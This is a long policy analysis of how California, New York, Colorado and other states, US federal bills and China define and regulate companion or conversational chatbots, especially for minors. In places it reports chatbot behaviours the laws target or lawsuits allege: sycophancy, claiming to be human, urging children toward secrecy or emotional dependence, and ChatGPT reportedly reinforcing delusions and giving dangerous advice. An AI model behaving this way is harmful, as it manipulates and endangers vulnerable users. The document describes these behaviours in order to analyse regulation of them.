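A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that AB 1064 "effectively BANS access of anyone under 18" to general-purpose AI. A general model could foreseeably give weight-loss tips that are harmless to most teenagers but encourage another's eating disorder, and the operator would be liable even if that teenager had never mentioned it. The coalition also thought no one could say objectively when an answer puts a child's beliefs ahead of the facts.

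The coalition was largely right about the standard. A language model can produce such a wide range of text that nobody can show it isn't foreseeably capable of giving a bad answer about food. But an operator could have complied without banning minors by offering teenagers a version without memory or unprompted emotional questions, which would have fallen outside the definition. The letter's claim that the bill covered general-purpose models as such doesn't account for this option.

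Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, he called the behaviours abhorrent but warned that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely and promised to work on a new bill building on SB 243.

Newsom's veto of AB 1064 is better explained by what the bill required than by how broadly it defined a companion chatbot. He had just signed SB 243, whose definition is probably broader. Operators of almost any chatbot could tolerate SB 243's requirement to keep a suicide protocol, but AB 1064's requirement that a chatbot be incapable of harm could lead companies to withhold even a narrow class of products from minors.

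### SB 1119: heavier duties on the same definition

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, the defendant in the Raine case, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Child-safety and civil-society groups criticised both its content and how the two had drafted it. One group, Children Now, complained of "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the measure, and legislators used its framework for SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023.

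Committee staff described the SB 243 definition differently as these bills progressed. In September 2025, a California Legislature analysis contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with platforms explicitly marketed as companions. The following June, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and simulated relationships. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) said that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots".

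The July analysis supports its view by noting that many general assistants speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had likened ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her* and announced that it could "act like a friend". These remarks would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT cannot meet social needs.

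The July reading also fits the statute best, because the definition doesn't mention marketing. TechNet, an industry group, agreed with that reading when it asked for lighter duties. It told the committee that the definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems", including assistants that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. That statement doesn't bind TechNet's members, but it will make it harder to claim that the industry understands the definition differently.

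Newsom signed SB 1119, short-titled "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) uses SB 243's definition of "companion chatbot", found in section 22601. It narrows coverage only slightly, by excluding chatbots that universities offer exclusively for educational settings and those that employers offer exclusively to staff for work.

Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. If an operator lets children use a companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and must reduce the risks it finds. By default, a child's account must have no memory between conversations and no push notifications, and must limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

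The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing fourteen things to a child. These include claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and using flattery out of proportion to the context. The chatbot must not try to diagnose or treat the child unless it is a medical device that the FDA regulates. This exception is of little use to generative therapy apps until the FDA authorises one of them.

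An independent auditor must check a product's compliance by January 2029, or before release if the product launches later, and then every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue.

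Under SB 243 alone, the maker of a general assistant had little reason to dispute the definition. It could keep a suicide protocol, post a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and otherwise operate as before. The definition matters more under SB 1119. If the assistant is a companion chatbot, a 17-year-old who spends an afternoon debugging code with it will be cut off after an hour, even if they have never discussed anything personal with it. The limit applies to the product, and the law does not treat homework separately.

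TechNet's objection to uniform time limits is strong for that student. The best answer is that a teenager can move from homework to a confession within one chat, and operators can't reliably predict which chats will do so. That justifies crisis protections throughout, but it is a weaker reason to time a coding session. The legislature could have applied the time limits only to personal conversations, although operators would then have had to monitor what children talk about.

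Between July and September, legislators responded to complaints about breadth mainly by softening the duties, and they left the definition unchanged. The July version included annual audits and punitive damages. It also required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk, while the final law lets operators give the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead.

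The final law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the break reminder every three hours, which avoids some of the overlap TechNet had complained about. But the deletion has no delayed start date. If it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws from 2026 do, the old duties will lapse six months before the new ones begin.

### New York's S9051B: almost any chatbot

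New York took a different approach in S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill after working with the state attorney general and Common Sense Media. Its other sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, cited Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the bill passed the Assembly unanimously.

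The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A chatbot can fit this definition without simulating a relationship, meeting social needs or remembering users. The bill also covers AI companions as defined in the 2025 law, but it omits that law's exclusions, so a general assistant can no longer avoid coverage by being primarily a work tool.

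The new exclusions are much narrower. A customer-service bot, or a tool for efficiency, research or technical help, is exempt only if the operator offers it solely for that purpose and it is "unable to respond" on other topics. Internal business systems are exempt without this condition. Being "unable" to respond is a hard standard for a language model to meet. When Weissman and colleagues told models not to give certain medical advice, the models often gave it anyway, and a customer-service bot told to discuss only broadband may likewise answer questions on other topics.

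Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) says that no ruling or regulation has settled whether general-purpose chatbots are covered. It is hard to see how the wording could exclude them, though. Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) also concludes that they can be covered.

The law prohibits twelve features for minors. In shortened form, a chatbot may not:

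1. suggest that it is human, alive or feels human emotions
2. claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
3. present outputs as its personal opinions or make emotional appeals
4. flatter the user or be sycophantic
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted
6. use health or personal information from a previous session, or from more than twelve hours ago
7. deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
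8. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general specifies by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
11. put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Two of the three behaviours that defined an AI companion in 2025, unprompted emotional questions and personal memory, are now prohibited features. The companion role used to determine which chatbots were covered, but the law now covers almost every chatbot and forbids it to act as a companion to a child.

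Some of the prohibitions affect ordinary tutoring. If a student asks which of two essay openings is better, "I prefer the second" looks like a prohibited opinion, while "the second is clearer" probably doesn't. A program that calls itself the student's tutor may be claiming a professional relationship. In a Future of Privacy Forum example that Brinsa relays, a child confides in a chatbot and it replies that it is proud of them, which a regulator could read as flattery or as simple encouragement. The text refers to outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so it is unclear whether one stray sentence is a violation.

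An earlier draft, the New York State Senate text from January 2026, would have gone further than the final law by prohibiting chatbots from calling themselves "I", "my" or "me". The draft was milder on flattery, which it would have prohibited only where it took priority over the user's safety. The final law drops that condition.

The memory rule could also make a chatbot less safe. In another Future of Privacy Forum example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. New York's law may forbid the chatbot from using the earlier mention of the allergy to warn the child. California's default against memory would allow the warning because it has an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. New York's law has no provision for a parent to switch memory back on.

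Operators can't avoid the law by not asking users' ages. Though a "covered minor" is someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, the operator may offer the prohibited features only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used an approved method to establish this. An adult who declines the age check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. A user's own statement of age is enough only if the user claims to be a minor. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

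The Business Council (2026), a New York business group, objected that the compulsory age checks in an earlier version of the bill contradicted its "actual knowledge" standard. The age check in the final text makes that standard largely irrelevant. The group also objected that the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools, and that objection still applies.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. Users can't sue under the law. The law's text and Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) both give a start date of 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave 1 June.

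A definition this broad may be harder to defend in court. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. The Californian committee's staff thought a state may restrict an AI operating on its own, and noted that a Florida judge had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in a suit over a boy's death. That case settled without an authoritative ruling, and it concerned a romantic chatbot. A judge may be more protective of a chatbot's opinion on an essay.

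There is still a reasonable case for covering all chatbots. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The study's examples of chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. If young people use all of them for the same purpose, a law limited to one kind of product will miss much of that use.

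### Leaving the definition

A company can try to avoid these duties by changing its product. The table shows how each change would probably affect a general assistant with memory.

| Change | California (SB 243 and SB 1119) | New York's 2025 law | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove memory between chats | Perhaps outside the definition | Probably outside | Covered, but largely complies with the memory rule |
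| Stop unprompted emotional questions | Covered | Outside | Covered, but complies with one prohibition |
| Market it as a work tool | Covered | Possibly exempt | Covered |
| Limit it strictly to coding help | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt if it cannot discuss anything else |
| Bar users under 18 | SB 243 applies, but most of SB 1119 does not | Covered | Covered, but may offer the features to adults after an age check |

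The easiest way for the operator to fall outside New York's 2025 law is to stop the assistant from asking unprompted emotional questions, which may take only a line in the system prompt. Suppose the operator does this but keeps the assistant's memory and its willingness to discuss the student's parents. The student can still confide in it, but that law no longer requires the operator to have a suicide protocol. This is definitional evasion in substance, even if the operator's motives are good, because the need for the protocol doesn't depend on who raised the subject.

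With S9051B, lawmakers wanted operators to make the same edit. Gonzalez's announcement, the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, describes the aim as keeping chatbots with unsafe features from minors, and Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists simulated companionship among those features. An operator that removes the questions complies with that part of the law but is still bound by the rest, including the rule on self-harm.

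Removing memory is a bigger sacrifice, because people also want an assistant to remember their coding projects. It might take the product outside California's definition if a court treats the ability to sustain a relationship as a requirement. Losing memory would address legislators' worry about attachment, since it is harder to form a friendship with a chatbot that forgets earlier conversations. But the law would also no longer require the product to have a suicide protocol, which can matter in a user's first conversation. A state could require crisis protocols for every chatbot that will discuss personal distress and use the companion definition only for duties about attachment.

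SB 1119 requires operators to turn off memory for children by default, but memory is part of what makes a general assistant count as a companion chatbot. An operator might argue that with memory off, the children's version no longer meets the definition, so the requirements don't apply to it. The argument probably fails, because the definition depends on what the system is capable of, and a parent can turn memory back on. The argument would be stronger for a separate children's product built without memory.

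Operators can also avoid most of SB 1119 by barring children. They must still check ages, or apply the children's protections to everyone, and publish how they do it, but they are exempt from the risk assessments, time limits and audits. Character.AI had already announced a ban on under-18s after several lawsuits. For a companion app with few teenage customers, a ban is probably cheaper than compliance. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 partly to prevent minors from losing access to chatbots, but SB 1119 still gives small operators a reason to exclude them. A ban would lose the makers of general assistants more business, because students are a large part of their market.

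## Other US states: broader definitions and negotiated exclusions

Colorado dropped the companion test before New York did. It enacted HB 1263, which covers most chatbots that the public can use, five months before S9051B became law. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve state laws on companion or conversational chatbots by September 2026. Most still require some sign of a relationship between user and bot, but the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader wording. When a definition covers nearly every chatbot, the exclusions determine which companies have to comply, and much of the lobbying in 2026 was about these exclusions.

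### Conversation or relationship

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), an official summary of the enacted law, gives a broad definition that covers any AI system that is "accessible to the general public" and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction through adaptive textual, visual, or aural communications". The definition does not depend on memory, emotional questions or social needs, so a general assistant that forgets every conversation still qualifies.

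An operator's best argument against coverage relies on the word "primarily". A coding agent that takes one instruction and then edits files for an hour arguably does not primarily simulate conversation. The argument is much weaker for ChatGPT, since most people use it through conversation.

Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps a relational test. Its main elements, as quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), are "adaptive, human-like responses", "anthropomorphic features" and a design to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The wording is close to that of California's SB 243. Oregon's SB 1546 also falls on the relational side of Tobey and colleagues' division. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that in several states, as in New York's 2025 law, a chatbot meets the definition only if it asks unprompted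 emotional or personal questions.

The two definitions differ in how they apply to an app that teaches Spanish by playing a waiter and forgets the user after each lesson. Colorado's definition covers the app unless an exclusion applies, because it simulates human conversation by design. Washington's probably doesn't, because the waiter cannot sustain a relationship. If the developer adds memory, so that the waiter asks about the user's family, the app comes much closer to meeting Washington's definition. Zweifel-Keegan warns that even a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty may end up operating a companion chatbot.

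Lawyers disagree about whether Connecticut's definition covers general assistants. Tobey and colleagues read it that way, but Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, name only Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as having the broadest approach. The question matters because Connecticut's duties are unusually strict. According to Tobey and colleagues, an operator may not offer a covered bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. This standard resembles the one in California's vetoed AB 1064.

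Enforcement also differs. Washington and Oregon let private parties sue, and Oregon sets statutory damages, whereas Colorado's bill left enforcement to the attorney general. A company might reasonably prefer a broad law that only one official can enforce to a narrow law that any user can sue under.

### Sole purpose, primary purpose and mere use

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), as the House amended it in April, contains eleven exclusions that use several different tests. The table applies some of them to a hypothetical assistant in a sports retailer's app, with California's rule for comparison. The assistant is built on a general language model and recommends running shoes and handles returns. It also chats about training, and injured customers sometimes tell it how low they feel.

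| Exclusion | What it turns on | Is the shoe assistant exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| California: customer service | Sole use | Probably not, because it also discusses training and injuries |
| Colorado: shopping and customer service | Primary design | Probably, even if many customers confide in it |
| Colorado: narrow topics | Design, plus inability to discuss self-harm | Only if the retailer can block such conversations |
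| Colorado: business tools | Primary design and marketing | No, because the retailer offers it to consumers |
| Colorado: internal business use | Sole use | No, though a version only for staff would be |
| Colorado: healthcare providers | Who uses the software | No, but a hospital running the same software would be |

Colorado exempts software "primarily designed" to help with transactions, including recommendations, orders, returns and customer support. The retailer is therefore exempt, although its assistant would probably fail California's "used only" test. Software's primary purpose does not reliably predict whether a customer will mention suicide, yet the exemption removes every duty under the law, including the duty to keep a suicide protocol.

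The original bill exempted tools designed for a "narrow and discrete topic". Sean Camacho, one of the bill's own sponsors, added in a *House Floor Amendment* that the tool must also be unable to generate sexually explicit content or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. The condition is sensible, but it does little about the shoe assistant, because an operator needs to qualify for only one exclusion and the customer-service exclusion has no such condition.

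It may also encourage worse answers. A bot that gives a suicidal user a hotline number and stops has probably not maintained a dialogue, but if it continues by asking whether the user is safe, the operator has a weaker claim to the exemption.

Camacho added the same condition to the exclusion for voice and text assistants on consumer devices. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* then relaxed the condition for these assistants by replacing "maintain" with "encourage". Under that wording, a smart speaker that discusses self-harm when the user raises it could still be exempt, provided it can't encourage the discussion.

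One Colorado exclusion covers software "primarily designed and marketed" for businesses, and another covers software that a business uses "solely for internal purposes". A general assistant sold to companies can therefore fall outside the law while the consumer edition, built on the same model, stays covered. Employees who confide in the business edition then have none of the law's protections.

Two exclusions in the House text depend on who uses the software rather than on its purpose. One exempts software "used by an entity subject to" the state's malpractice statute. Read literally, this would exempt a hospital's chatbot even if the hospital built it as a friend for lonely patients. Legislators may have reasoned that hospitals already answer to other regulators, but those regulators do not necessarily require crisis protocols for chatbots.

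### Chatbots inside other software

The most disputed exclusion concerned chatbots housed within another service. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026 by a news site on AI policy, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's SB 1546. The six had a structure similar to Oregon's but differed from it in three ways:

- All except Georgia's exempted chatbots embedded in another service.
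- They limited who could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- They chose their words carefully on when an operator must treat a user as a minor. Arizona's rules for minors covered only "an account holder who is a minor", which would leave out a child using a free chatbot without an account.

Transformer pointed out that the first difference could exempt Google's and Meta's popular chatbots, which are built into products people already use. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that legislators would believe they had fixed the problem while minors remained unprotected.

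Transformer documented Google's support for the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and reported that a Google representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The claim that someone had coordinated the six bills was an inference from their similar wording. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, went further and described a familiar practice in which lobbyists supply whole bills and use proxy groups to simulate local support. The article included no model bill or draft from Google, and neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exclusions. Legislators often copy each other's bills, so similar wording is only moderate evidence of a common author. The same industry-friendly additions in five states are stronger evidence that someone was asking for them.

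Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google was consistent about what it wanted when it worked with legislators on individual provisions. That is ordinary lobbying, but it could produce much the same text as a model bill.

Bagchi's substantive objection was that a company can't verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy, so even the limited duties in Hawaii's bill could push companies to check ages or collect too much data on behaviour. NetChoice (2026), another trade group, later asked Colorado for objective safety criteria, flexible compliance standards and practical ways to estimate age. These requests are reasonable, but they concern how a covered company should comply and don't justify exempting a chatbot inside a larger app from telling a suicidal user about a crisis line.

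The bills changed after Transformer's comparison. Arizona's governor vetoed the state's bill in June. Hawaii enacted a law, but apparently without the exclusion for embedded AI features. Tobey and colleagues say it is the only one of the twelve laws with no exceptions for business uses or narrow functions. Nebraska enacted a conversational-service law, although its bill had looked likely to die in committee. Idaho and Nebraska probably kept some version of the exclusion, since MultiState says most of the laws exempt AI features in other software.

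Colorado's April House text had no exclusion for features embedded in other programs. On 5 May the Senate committee restored one in a narrower form. It exempts a feature within another program if the feature is not designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence, and is not "a conversational artificial intelligence service or a feature of a social media platform". This clause must have survived into the enacted law, because the state's later draft rules interpret it.

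The clause is badly drafted. If the phrase "not a conversational artificial intelligence service" describes the feature, the exclusion exempts only features that the law never covered. The clause makes more sense if the phrase describes the surrounding program. The exclusion would then exempt a chatbot in a spreadsheet but not a new character inside ChatGPT.

On that reading, Meta's chatbot inside Instagram stays covered because Instagram is a social media platform. Whether a chatbot inside a messaging app such as WhatsApp is covered depends on a definition elsewhere in Colorado law. Google's Gemini would be covered as a stand-alone app but probably exempt as a side panel in a document. If so, a student who wrote an essay about their parents' divorce and then began confiding in the side panel would have fewer protections than one who confided in the Gemini app.

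### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general did not have to write rules for the chatbot law but chose to. The office's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, says that rules would help clarify companies' obligations. The Colorado Department of Law's draft of 11 August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), clarifies them mainly by listing factors that the department will weigh.

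The draft brings the companion test back through the exclusions. To decide whether a service is "designed to simulate emotional companionship", and so can't use the embedded exclusion, the department would consider whether it:

- has personalised dialogue and lets users give it a name, gender, avatar or backstory
- was trained or released in a way that promoted sycophancy or simulated empathy, or failed to address them
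- recalls users' characteristics, preferences and past conversations.

A side panel that remembers users and flatters them could therefore lose its exemption even if its maker advertises it for editing documents. This partly closes the gap for Gemini, but it also leaves Colorado with the same arguments about memory and tone that a broad definition was supposed to avoid.

A separate list of factors, on whether a service encourages emotional dependence, includes whether the operator tests its safeguards, keeps them working after updates and promptly fixes weaknesses. Safety testing is normally a duty of companies that a law already covers, but here it would also help decide whether an embedded chatbot is covered at all. A careful operator might therefore earn an exemption by doing voluntarily what the law would have required, which is a good incentive provided the operator keeps testing once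 it is exempt.

The law requires an operator to take "reasonable measures" to prevent responses to minors that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. Under the August draft, the department would look for periodic tests with realistic scenarios involving minors. The tests should cover whether the chatbot claims to be human, asks a child to keep conversations secret, presents itself as the child's most important relationship, or uses loneliness and guilt to keep the child talking. The department would also consider whether the operator monitored the service, acted on user reports and retested after updates.

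This is more useful than the word "reasonable" alone because a company can turn it into a test plan. But it sets no pass mark, so a chatbot that asks for secrecy in one of ten thousand test conversations might or might not satisfy the department.

For sexual content, the law requires "technically feasible" measures instead. The draft's factors for judging feasibility include substantially altering the service or "choosing not to deploy" it. Almost any safeguard counts as feasible under those factors, because a company can always withdraw its product.

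The draft only partly addresses the privacy objection. An operator could not make government identification the sole way to prove age, and should delete age data once they are no longer needed for compliance. But it would have to reassess its estimates of users' ages using signals that include their conversations, such as repeated mentions of high school. Bagchi's worry about behavioural data was justified, although chatbot operators process those conversations anyway.

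The draft also affects who counts as an operator. It would treat a company as making a service publicly available if the company develops the service and offers it to the public, including by licensing it to a third party. A developer that licenses a finished chatbot to a retailer could therefore be an operator alongside the retailer. It is less clear whether this covers a developer that supplies only a model, because a model without an interface isn't obviously a conversational service. A person who downloads open weights and runs a companion at home would probably still fall outside the law, because the draft refers to systems that someone makes available to consumers directly through a product or service.

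The department issued interim draft rules on 6 October, with an effective date of 1 January 2027, and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this statement was not binding. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer and children's organisations asked for stronger rules. The Chamber's complaint about timing is fair, because the chatbot law takes effect on 1 January in any case and companies have had to prepare for a broad law while its interpretation was still changing.

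### User thresholds and the federal bills

Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083 proposed a threshold of 1 million monthly active users. Utah was not among the twelve states with companion or conversational laws in September 2026, and Nebraska's law on conversational services is separate from LB 1083. Gluck and Fryc counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, so most proposals have had no legal effect.

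A user threshold is easy to understand and spares small companies the cost of compliance. It is a doubtful test for emotional harm, because a companion app with 50,000 devoted users may endanger each user more than a general assistant with 50 million occasional users does. A company near the limit could also avoid the rule by splitting its users among several apps, unless the law counted the apps together. Thresholds suit expensive duties such as audits better than crisis protocols, which cost a small company little.

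Colorado's August draft would cover operators of every size, but each would have to report which of five size bands it belongs to, from fewer than 500,000 monthly users to more than 10 million. Operators would also report their total number of conversations, so that readers could interpret the number of crisis referrals.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbot operators to verify users' ages. A bot can qualify as a companion through either its design or its marketing, so removing the word "friend" from an advertisement would not exempt a product that the company had built to act as a friend.

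The Spanish waiter and the shoe assistant would probably both stay outside the GUARD Act's companion test. A general assistant is harder to classify. The dispute over what its operator designed it to do would be much the same as under New York's 2025 law, but an operator that lost would have to bar minors.

A House committee has approved the KIDS Act package, another set of proposals. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it includes a bill on "exploitative bots" with disclosure rules, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use and mental-health safeguards. In September 2026, Congress was still considering several chatbot proposals, according to Tobey and colleagues.

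Congress could pass a federal standard that overrides the state laws, but earlier attempts at a general override have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation that would override many of those laws but leave lawful child-safety rules in place. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and MultiState described comprehensive federal legislation as still stalled in mid-2026.

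The child-safety exception gives states a reason to present chatbot laws as protection for minors. It may not save all of Colorado's law, which also requires disclosures and a suicide protocol for adults. Supporters of an override complain that companies face a patchwork of state rules. MultiState thinks the states are moving towards a consensus. Eichen and Leong also find the laws more alike than different, but they call scope the most consequential variation. A company may therefore be unsure which states' laws cover it, even if the duties are similar.

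### Suing without a product category

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes eight separate but coordinated cases in state courts. The states rely on consumer-protection law and allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, did not adequately disclose known risks, and designed the chatbot to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer.

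*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer, reports that the states accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said it did this "all while pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system is perfect. Florida had already sued the company in June.

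None of these states needs to prove that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot, a therapist or a conversational service. OpenAI can't win by showing that people mainly use ChatGPT for work, although that might affect what a court thinks users expected. States can also use this approach for past conduct and where there is no chatbot statute. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed broad chatbot laws, but these don't take effect until 2027, and Arizona is suing four months after its governor vetoed a chatbot bill.

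The cases also concern capability as well as role. Xinhua reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) refers to another capability risk. A companion law would not address either issue. A court may also be reluctant to address them under a consumer statute, because a self-improving model might endanger people who are not OpenAI's customers and have not relied on anything the company told them.

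The states lack a rule that other companies can read in advance. OpenAI said it wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position is self-interested, but the limit is real, since a judgment against OpenAI would not oblige a small companion app to keep a suicide protocol. Eight courts could also reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. A claim of deception depends partly on the company's promises, so it is easier to bring against an operator that advertises safety than against one that says little. The states' complaint about manipulative design depends less on those promises, but they still have to persuade a court that the design was unlawful.

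Lawsuits are also slow. States sued Meta over harm to children in 2023. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement before the OpenAI cases began. A settlement that large can change how an industry behaves, but it comes years after the conduct. A statute can require an operator to test its chatbot and report on its crisis referrals before anyone proves an injury.

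A state can combine the two approaches. Colorado's bill made violating the chatbot rules a deceptive trade practice under the state's existing consumer-protection law. The attorney general would have to show that the product met the definition and that the operator broke a specific duty, but not that a particular advertisement had misled anyone.

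## China and the United Kingdom: rules for emotional interaction

Colorado's draft rules treat memory, a name and simulated empathy as signs that a chatbot offers companionship. China has made emotional interaction the basis of a national regulation, in force since July 2026. In June 2026, the United Kingdom announced that it would restrict intimate features for under-18s in chatbots, including general assistants.

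### China's two definitions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025), the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on 27 December 2025. They covered any product or service for the Chinese public that uses AI to simulate human personality traits, thought patterns and communication styles, and interacts with people emotionally through text, images, audio, video or other means. The draft listed no exclusions, so it arguably covered even a customer-service bot that apologised warmly for a late parcel.

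The administration and four other government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* includes a full translation. Article 2 now covers "continuous emotional interaction services" that simulate a natural person's personality traits, thinking patterns and communication style. The article's examples are emotional care, companionship and support. Other translations use "sustained" or "ongoing" instead of "continuous".

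| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction |
| Exclusions | None listed | Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and research, if they involve no sustained emotional interaction |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian must consent to other services for under-14s |
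| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| User states an intention to commit suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder about time spent |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

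China's rules exempt services such as work assistants only if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction, so a work assistant that provides such interaction is not exempt. A Chinese-language summary by the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) includes this condition. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes the exemption more broadly, reporting that the rules leave out "task-oriented AI applications" such as work assistants.

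Read this way, the exclusion removes nothing that the definition covers. One reading of Colorado's clause on embedded chatbots has the same problem. The exclusion still helps companies by naming the products that regulators mostly don't have in mind.

### What providers must do

Article 8 prohibits "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming users' real relationships. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact. Both rules protect adults as well as children. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes this as a major difference from US state laws, which concentrate on suicide, disclosure and minors. It also acknowledges that what harmlessly comforts one person can make another dependent, so regulators will find article 8 much harder to apply than a rule about crisis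 hotlines.

Providers must also tell users that they are talking to AI, let them leave easily, and let them copy or delete their chat records. They need separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations. They must collect details such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact, which makes it possible to intervene in a crisis but prevents users from confiding in a companion anonymously.

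In the translated text, the two-hour reminder applies to all users, and those who seem over-reliant on the service get a separate warning that the content is AI-generated. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* instead describes the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who seem over-reliant.

A provider must carry out a security assessment and report it to the provincial regulator when it launches a covered service or adds related functions to an existing one. It must do so again when it passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report covers crisis handling, training data, complaints, and how long people use the service. App stores must check that companion apps have met these requirements and can reject or remove apps that have not.

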